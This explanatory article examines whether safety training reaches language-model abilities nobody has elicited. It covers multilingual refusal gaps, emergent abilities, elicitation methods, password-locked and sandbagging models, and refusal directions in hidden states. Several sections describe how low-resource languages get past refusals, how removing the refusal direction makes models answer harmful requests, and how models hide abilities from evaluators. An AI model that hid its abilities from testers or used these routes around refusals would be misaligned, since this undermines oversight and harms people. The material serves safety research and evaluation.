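# Should safety training target capabilities nobody has yet elicited from a model?

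## What safety training does and what it may leave uncovered

In safety training, a developer teaches a large language model to refuse or redirect harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities before this stage, from a body of text too large for anyone to read. The developer therefore has to decide what a model should refuse without a full list of what it can do. Some abilities become known only after release. Others do not exist yet when safety training ends, because a model can go on learning from further training or from material a user gives it. It is an open question how far safety training can cover such abilities in advance, and by what means.

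Suppose a developer writes safety examples in forty languages, but not in Faroese, which has some tens of thousands of speakers. A few months after release, a user finds that the model reads and writes Faroese fluently, an ability nobody at the company had checked for. In English, the model reliably refuses to help someone stalk a former partner. Whether it also refuses in Faroese depends on how it learned to refuse.

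### Where a model's abilities come from

Development starts with pretraining. The developer runs text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next piece of text, and when it is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct text more likely. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the field by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

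At this stage, the model learns whatever helps it predict the text, which can include tax law, chess notation or Faroese, without anyone choosing those subjects. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

Most developers publish little about their data, but the Swiss project Apertus is an exception. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) reports pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Language-identification software found 1,811 languages in that text. The team built a toxicity filter for only nine languages, and in each of those it removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores.

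### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. It learns these behaviors in post-training. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples. For refusal training, those examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Developers also include harmless requests with useful answers, since a model trained only on refusals may start refusing everything.

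The other main method is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known version, people compare answers and say which they prefer. People cannot rate millions of answers, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences and score the answers. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on how to put hard limits on what models can do, that the reward model learns from the behaviours in its training data and may not capture the right preferences in domains those data never explored. For example, if no rater ever judged an answer in Faroese, the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores one.

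The Apertus post-training data contain 149 languages, and one of the main conversational collections, with 1.3 million examples, covers eight. Refusal examples at that stage can therefore cover at most 149 of the 1,811 languages in the pretraining text, about 8%. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the pretraining data may contain too little text in many of the other 1,662 languages for the model to have learned to read them. Only testing would show which ones it did learn.

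Published tests of commercial models show a similar difference in breadth. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on knowledge tests in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Its single-message tests of harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, all widely spoken. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service. The training data may well cover more languages than these tests do, but the published results don't measure how the model handles harmful requests in Yoruba.

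The same system card also illustrates how refusal training leaves knowledge in place. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards, and used an early one for several of its tests of dangerous biological knowledge because refusals were lowering the scores. Siddiqui and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal, because training on demonstrations or preferences mostly changes whether a model shows an ability, and the ability itself survives.

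Safety training can begin before post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a safety stage between pretraining and post-training, whose benefits lasted even when later fine-tuning used only general data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests interventions that begin even earlier, at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. These interventions reduced general abilities only minimally. Their effects on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, were small and depended on how the researchers sampled the model's answers. Starting earlier may make safe behavior last longer, but it does not by itself add missing languages, such as Faroese, to the safety data.

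### Abilities, found and unfound

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model that fails at a task under one set of conditions may manage it under another. A latent capability is something a model can already do, given the right prompt, tools or light training, but that nobody has yet got it to do. Elicitation means getting the model to show that ability.

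*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model can expose different fractions of its latent behaviour. A test that finds nothing therefore shows only that the method used did not elicit the capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on models that researchers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so the researchers knew the ability was present. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a common elicitation method. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations is the most widely used method, and a strong one.

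The remaining term is transfer, which means that a trained behaviour appears in cases the training data did not contain. All safety training depends on it, since users never phrase their requests exactly as the examples do. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured transfer in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, under limits on what they could do. Training on task success alone made the agents better at permitted work but also more likely to break the limits when doing so helped them succeed. Safety training reduced those violations on 24 new tasks, including some that stated the limits in different words, and the agents still did the permitted work. It also helped when a limit applied to each account separately, although in training it had applied only to the total. These new cases were still fairly similar to the training data, and a new language is probably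 a bigger change than a reworded limit.

### Three situations that look alike

Talk of "abilities nobody has elicited" covers several situations, and they call for different responses.

A model may have an ability at release that nobody has found. In the example, the model could already read Faroese when it shipped, and one test question would have shown this. Better searching helps find such abilities, but only where someone thinks to search.

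A user may also be able to reach a known ability through an unfamiliar form of request. The developer knew that the model could explain how to track a person's phone, and trained it to refuse when the purpose was stalking. The Faroese request is for the same help, and it could equally be written in a cipher or sent in an unusual file format. The developer has already taught the relevant refusal, so the outcome depends on whether that refusal transfers to these forms.

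Finally, a model may learn a skill after its safety training. If the pretraining text in the example had contained no Faroese, a user could still paste a grammar and a dictionary into the prompt, and the model might learn enough from them to follow a request. This is in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. A company might also fine-tune the model on Faroese newspapers. In both cases, no search before release could have found an ability to read Faroese, because the model did not have it yet. The developer can only try to make refusals hold up as the model gains new skills.

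The borders between these situations are not sharp. When a model reads Faroese after some fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the language or may have brought out an ability it already partly had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation, and treats the distinction as essential for evaluating both capability and safety. As a rough rule, an ability was probably latent if a handful of examples brings it out, and probably new if it takes a large corpus. One event can also belong to two of these situations. The Faroese user's message reveals that the model can read the language, which nobody had found before, and also reaches a known ability, explaining how to track a phone, in a new form.

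### The 2023 hypothesis

Much of the debate goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety-trained models could still produce what their developers had trained them to avoid. The first is that a model's objectives can conflict, since it learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. The second, mismatched generalization, is that a model's abilities extend to domains its safety training does not cover. The paper argues that because pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, a model gains many abilities that no safety example covers. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model understands and follows it, and its safety training does not affect the response.

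Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not by itself close this gap. More pretraining expands what a model can do, but its refusals may not expand at the same rate. GPT-4, the newer of the two OpenAI models they tested, could follow instructions in a form that its predecessor could not, and its safeguards were weaker in that form than in plain English. They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that runs on a weaker model cannot flag text that the weaker model cannot read. In the Faroese case, such a filter would let both the request and the answer through. Because new abilities are hard to anticipate, they expected future models to need safeguards built on models of similar strength.

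Their evidence was limited, as they acknowledged. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed what their safety data contained, so the claim that certain inputs were missing from it was inferred from the models' behaviour. Those models date from spring 2023 and are long out of use. But Bengio and colleagues still list the underlying worry in 2026, giving the example of safeguards that fail when a prompt is in a language uncommon in the training data. They add that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

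*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides newer experimental support. In its experiments, student systems learned to fly a quadcopter or, as language-model agents, to manage customer records by imitating either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. On the training tasks, both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate. The error was 0.1 for each in the quadcopter setting, and 1.38 against 1.00 for the language model, with overlapping margins. On new tasks, the students of the safe teacher had considerably more trouble generalizing, which a developer who looked only at the training scores would have missed. The experiments tested generalization across tasks and are not direct evidence about languages, but they show the same pattern that Wei and colleagues described.

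Parity between a model's safeguards and its capabilities is easier to achieve with filters than with the model's own refusals. A filter built from the same model can read Faroese if the model can, even if nobody foresaw that ability. But the model itself may understand a harmful request in Faroese and still fail to refuse it.

### What it would mean to "target" such abilities

Taken most literally, targeting unelicited capabilities means guessing which abilities the model may have and adding training examples for them. This is feasible for languages, because catalogues of them exist and a developer can have refusal examples translated into several hundred, including Faroese. Most other abilities have no such catalogue. Siddiqui and colleagues note that demonstrating the right behaviour requires identifying the wrong behaviour, which is often not trivial, and that demonstrations can lead to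 over-refusal. Over-refusal is at least controllable for familiar kinds of request. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them on Anthropic's chat service.

A developer can also try to train a model to refuse requests based on what they would bring about, regardless of wording or language. This doesn't require a list of hidden abilities, but it depends entirely on refusals transferring beyond the training examples, and how well they transfer between languages has to be measured. A developer can get a rough estimate beforehand by leaving a few languages out of the safety data and counting how often the model refuses harmful requests in them. However, success in languages that someone thought to hold out is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody thought of.

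The last option is to remove abilities that nobody needs. One version, called scoping, limits a model to the abilities its purpose requires. Developers can filter the pretraining text or train the model afterwards to lose particular knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues are cautious about both methods because filtering works only if the developer finds nearly all the documents that give rise to an ability, and unlearning can leave traces from which the ability later returns.

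It also matters which ability the developer removes. Removing Faroese would shut out its speakers to prevent misuse by a few of them. Removing a body of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more lethal, would be far better, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it in any language, including those that nobody knows it can read. But this only helps with harms that depend on special knowledge. Advice on stalking a former partner draws on ordinary facts about phones, schedules and addresses, which the model needs for many harmless purposes, so the developer must still rely on refusal to prevent that kind of harm.

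## How abilities go unnoticed before release and are found later

Earlier models are an unreliable guide to what a new one can do, because a larger model can do well at tasks its predecessors failed almost completely. Even after a model is trained, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody words the request better, adds a tool or lets the model work for longer.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

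Language models get steadily better at predicting text as they grow, and researchers can extrapolate this improvement from small models to large ones. Jason Wei and colleagues (not the Wei of *Jailbroken*) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do not follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Accuracy on tasks that test such an ability stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises far above it. Scale can mean the amount of computation, the number of weights or the size of the training data.

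*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A developer who had tested only the two smaller models would have had little reason to plan for a score of 80%.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring could create such jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that many benchmarks give credit only for a fully correct answer, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

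| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success per step from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the success rate for the whole task by about 11 percentage points. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase half as large, adds another 49 points. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would therefore show a sudden jump, while one that counts correct steps would show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues re-plotted published results using measures that give partial credit and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

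This is only partly reassuring for a developer. Partial scores can give early warning, but a user who wants the finished result still sees the model go from almost certain failure to likely success. All-or-nothing tests can also miss an emerging ability entirely. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a test with 100 attempts would record no successes about nine times out of ten.

Later studies found some jumps that finer scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, to test models throughout their training. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures: the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and the average squared error of its probabilities. All three improved only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

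*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models fell into separate clusters even when scored on a continuous measure, each model's worst error on any single token of the answer. Chance may therefore affect whether a training run produces an ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but in small models, which are weak evidence about commercial ones.

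Researchers have made some progress in forecasting emergent abilities. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily, while performance on hard questions fell before it recovered. The two patterns cancelled out at first, keeping the average flat. The average rose sharply once performance on easy questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo used these patterns to predict where the sharp rise would begin and how well larger models would perform. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes emergent abilities as hard to predict from smaller models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes whether they appear suddenly as disputed.

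All these forecasts need a benchmark for the ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* notes that some researchers use "emergent" more broadly, for any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained for, such as analogical or legal reasoning. That meaning is closer to the problem facing safety training, because an ability can improve smoothly and still surprise a developer who never thought to measure it.

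### Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that finding dangerous abilities requires testing models at the upper limit of what they can do. A tester can improve the prompt, such as by adding worked examples or asking the model to reason step by step, give the model tools such as a web browser, allow more computing time, or fine-tune the model lightly on the task. Users can also do most of this after release.

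These methods help with different tasks, which makes their effects hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed them in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trained a model with an amount of computation C, and a new technique raises its score on a benchmark. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training computation needed to reach the same score without the technique.

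Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic after its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A few entries show how much the figures vary:

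| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
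| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They could often give only a lower bound and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on one benchmark also improves a model less overall than 20 times more training would, because extra training tends to help with many tasks at once. The low costs are more certain, and they mean that many people besides the developer can extend what a model does.

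Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured a later technique in the same unit. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through problems at length before answering. On a test of difficult science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have done with about 9 times more training computation. Across several models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that roughly half the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking. Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each newer one was built on.

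Experiments on individual models have had more mixed results. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, measured GPT-4 on 195 multi-step tasks, such as repairing a server. The raw pretrained model completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised success to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's fine-tuning had apparently already brought out most of the ability METR could elicit, although METR expected that much more improvement was possible.

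A scaffold is the software that lets a model act repeatedly and use tools, and its effect is disputed. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models and found that, in the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On one benchmark, the same change improved some models and made others worse. By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for two specialised coding scaffolds over METR's own general ones, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

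These results are compatible if a poor scaffold hides much of a model's ability while several competent ones bring out about the same amount. METR's earlier experiment supports this reading. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent, though all three used the same model.

### Giving the model more time

Much of the recent evidence that tests understate ability comes from raising the limit on computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as tests usually allow. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers per run and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was correct. Larger token budgets considerably improved results on cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and general software tasks. Newer models usually reached higher scores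 at large budgets, so a fixed limit may hide more of their ability than it did with older models.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate drops to 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

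Extra computation does not help on every task. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 32 million tokens instead of 8 million in one of its coding scaffolds, the model's estimated time horizon barely changed. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In some runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether its answer was right, a check that many real tasks lack.

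In AISI's data on cybersecurity and software engineering, the computation a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A team testing whether a model can do a week of human work can therefore estimate beforehand how much computation to allow. However, individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has not tested it in other fields.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

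*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of hiding an ability behind a trigger phrase, or password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result to each model's performance when given the password.

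Fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a full solution contains far more information than the choice of one option. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

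Elicitation was less successful when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked model ended up outperforming the weaker one, but often fell well short of what the password unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in maths, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce. An ability that exceeds human skill could also be hard to elicit, since nobody could write the demonstrations.

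In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless they received a password. A second team had to find out which two were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. Better prompts did not reliably recover the lost performance. Training the models to stop refusing did not help, because the password-locked models were giving wrong answers rather than refusing.

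Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both locked models, but the demonstration had to come from the right test. One model underperformed on many tests, and an example from one test usually improved its results on others. The other underperformed only on one set of hacking tasks, and examples from other tests did not improve its results there. This seriously limits the method's use for finding unforeseen abilities, because evaluators can't prepare a demonstration of a task they haven't thought of.

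Even with the right examples, fine-tuning does not always recover more of a model's hidden ability than prompting does. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tested two password-locked versions of a Mistral model. Ordinary fine-tuning brought them to average accuracies between 18% and 39%, whereas five worked examples in the prompt brought them to 51% and 58%. Fine-tuning worked better on a larger Mistral model whose prompt told it to underperform. It raised the model's score on general knowledge questions from 24% to 68%, while worked examples lowered it to 16%.

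All these experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock is a simple rule and that they had specifically trained their models in the hidden skill before locking it. An ability that a model picked up from scattered passages of pretraining text may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, the researchers locked models from the start of training instead of afterwards, and unlocking took two to four times as much data.

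### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Fine-tuning can also improve a model that isn't hiding anything. In Taylor and colleagues' study, one unlocked model gained 10 percentage points on a science test after training on a single demonstration. The model that had hidden its hacking ability gained about 35 points, although its password unlocked only 13. The other 22 points may include both ability that the password didn't fully bring out and new skill, but the scores alone aren't enough to separate them.

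Greenblatt and colleagues proposed an informal test. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt at hand, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable as long as it does not supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French dictionary. The definition excludes latent capabilities that only fine-tuning brings out.

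Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, drew the line differently. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, given limits on sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more frequent, and creation if it enlarges the set.

Reinforcement learning can seem to create an ability when it is only eliciting one the model already had. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. For an answer with original probability p and reward R, the probability after ideal training is proportional to p × exp(R/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts and all its other answers earn the same lower reward. If the difference in reward divided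 by β is about 7, right and wrong answers become equally likely. If it is 10, the model is right about 96% of the time. Training has then raised its score from 0.1% to 96%, although the model could already produce all of those correct answers.

Li and Liu also describe tasks that require a long series of unlikely steps. Ordinary sampling almost never completes them, so rewarding the final answer gives the model little to learn from. Developers may need to add a search procedure, feedback on intermediate steps or new tools, which Li and Liu treat as expanding what the model can reach. Other tasks depend on information the model lacks, which training has to supply.

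In practice, the boundary between teaching an ability and eliciting it depends on how thoroughly someone tests the model. Suppose a model writes a correct paragraph of Faroese once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who samples ten answers will almost certainly conclude that it cannot write Faroese and that later fine-tuning taught it to. With 10,000 samples, the tester would find about ten correct paragraphs and regard the same fine-tuning as elicitation. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no single correct measure, and their paper contains no experiments, but they usefully suggest sampling the original model many times before claiming that training gave it a new ability.

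### Cases after release

Published evidence seldom shows what a developer tested and expected before releasing a model, so it is hard to establish that the model had an ability its developer did not foresee. Even failures to bring out an ability that a model already has are poorly documented outside the laboratory. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that researchers knew of only a few natural examples. They mention a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could evidently do better, but they openly gave better answers to other users, so the finding is weak evidence of an unnoticed ability.

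AISI's tests provide a stronger case. The institute built a long simulated cyberattack, called The Last Ones, that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower token limit would have recorded a failure even for a model that could finish with more. This is good evidence that a standard test can miss a serious ability, but AISI does not say what the models' developers had found or expected.

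The institute had already reported in March 2026 that testing models with modest limits on computation understated their cybersecurity abilities. A developer could therefore have expected a higher score with more computing time, even without knowing which additional tasks the model would complete.

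## How refusal is represented in a model and carries across languages

Refusal training may teach a model to refuse particular wordings, or to recognise harmful requests more generally. Researchers can look inside the model for evidence of which it has learned. Comparing languages is a convenient test, because researchers can put the same request to the model in dozens of them.

### Finding the refusal direction

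Each layer of a language model represents each token of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. The numbers serve as coordinates, so a hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Requests that the model handles in similar ways tend to have hidden states that are close together.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in this space largely determines whether a model refuses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used the same method to compare languages. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in a language and ran each one through the model. They recorded the hidden state just after the end of the request, where the model has read all of it and is about to answer. Then they averaged the hidden states in each group and subtracted one average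 from the other:

r = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(yⱼ)

Here h(x) is the hidden state for request x, the xᵢ are the n harmful requests, and the yⱼ are the m harmless ones. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 3) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0). Averaging cancels out much of what varies between requests, such as topic and length, and leaves the difference between the two groups.

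The difference might still reflect something that merely accompanies harm, such as violent vocabulary. The researchers therefore add it to the model's hidden states while the model is running:

h′ = h + αr

Each layer yields a candidate for the direction r, and the researchers keep the one that most affects refusals on a separate set of requests. They add r at a strength set by α, a number between 0 and 1. If the model now refuses requests it would otherwise have answered, r influences refusal and does not just correlate with it. Removing r makes the model answer most harmful requests.

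### What safety fine-tuning changes

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how such a direction might arise. They built an artificial language in which each request combines a task with an object, as in "design a bicycle" or "design a bomb". Whether a request is safe depends on the combination, since asking for the history of bombs is harmless. They trained small models on this language, fine-tuned them to give a fixed empty answer to unsafe combinations, and repeated the main measurements on two Llama models with ordinary written instructions.

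Researchers measured how far each request's hidden state lay from the average unsafe one, then subtracted its distance from the average safe one. A positive result means the request lies closer to the safe group. After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. A single direction accounted for about 62% of the spread in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. That fits well with the finding that one direction accounts for much of a model's refusal behavior.

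Training changed the weights only slightly. The change had almost no effect on safe requests, and it moved unsafe ones in directions that the original weights hardly used. When Jain and colleagues made the change larger than training had, the model trained with their weakest method became more robust and still did well on safe requests.

They also gave some tasks a second name that never appeared in the safety data, similar to making a request in another language. The model had learned in earlier training that both names meant the same task. When it answered unsafe requests that used the second name, the hidden states for those requests lay close to the safe cluster, and the weight changes from safety fine-tuning barely affected them. This suggests a plausible mechanism for the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the model has learned to refuse but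 the unfamiliar form of the request does not trigger the refusal.

Jain and colleagues examined only the requests that got past the model's refusals, so their measurements show what a failure looks like but give little evidence of how common failures are. Real languages also have more in common than two arbitrary names for a task do. Training on millions of translated pages would tend to make a model represent a Spanish request much like its English equivalent, so transfer between languages could be considerably better than in the artificial case.

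### A direction that many languages share

Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful test requests into 13 languages and measured how often three models complied. They translated the answers back into English, and a classifier then sorted them into refusals and compliance. Five of the 14 languages show the range:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
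| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction computed from English requests also works in other languages. Adding it to Gemma 2 reduced compliance to zero in most of the languages they tested. Directions computed from German or Thai requests worked about as well, and the directions from different languages were nearly parallel. This suggests that the model does not have a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

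Wang and colleagues argue that Llama complied with 29% of the harmful requests in Korean because it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each hidden state's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means the groups form tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Chinese and Thai. The harmful requests that the model answered lay between the two clusters. When the researchers shifted the hidden states of those requests by the average difference between answered and refused ones, the model refused nearly all of them.

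In these languages, then, the refusal mechanism works when something activates it, but the earlier step of recognizing harm is weak. This is fairly encouraging for safety training in general, since a developer would only have to help the model detect harm in each language, not teach it to refuse all over again.

Yoruba is a partial exception. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. The silhouette score alone does not predict refusal. On Llama, the score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, but the model complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

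Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. This makes the finding less useful for a language nobody has tested, because the developer does not know whether the model refuses reliably in that language.

### Where the shared direction weakens

Yoruba was also the only one of the 14 languages that was clearly low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more low-resource languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The last column below gives the relative reduction, the fall in compliance divided by the original rate.

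| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance | Compliance with English direction added | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | about 1% | 96% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | – | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% | 53% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% | 53% |

The English direction reduced compliance by more percentage points in Tajik and Bashkir (49 and 47) than in Belarusian (24). But it almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and only halved it in the other two languages. In the earlier Yoruba result on Gemma 2, compliance also fell by about half, from 58% to 28%.

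The separation scores suggest why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses when a request lies beyond 10 on a scale along the refusal direction. In English, harmful requests average 14 and harmless ones 2, so the model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. In Tajik, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 3. Adding 5 to every request's position brings the average harmful Tajik request to 10, so the model refuses about half of them. This example reproduces the pattern Ivanova found.

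Adding the direction tests the mechanism but does not fix the problem, because it also moves the average harmless Tajik request from 3 to 8, which pushes some harmless requests across the line. A fixed shift cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones if the model does not distinguish them. The model has to learn to represent them differently.

Ivanova found signs that Qwen2.5 represents something about harm in Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where the English direction works best, but the two were more similar around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match came earlier, around layers 20 to 25. A signal at an unusual depth may not connect with the mechanism that produces refusals, and researchers who examine only one layer can miss it.

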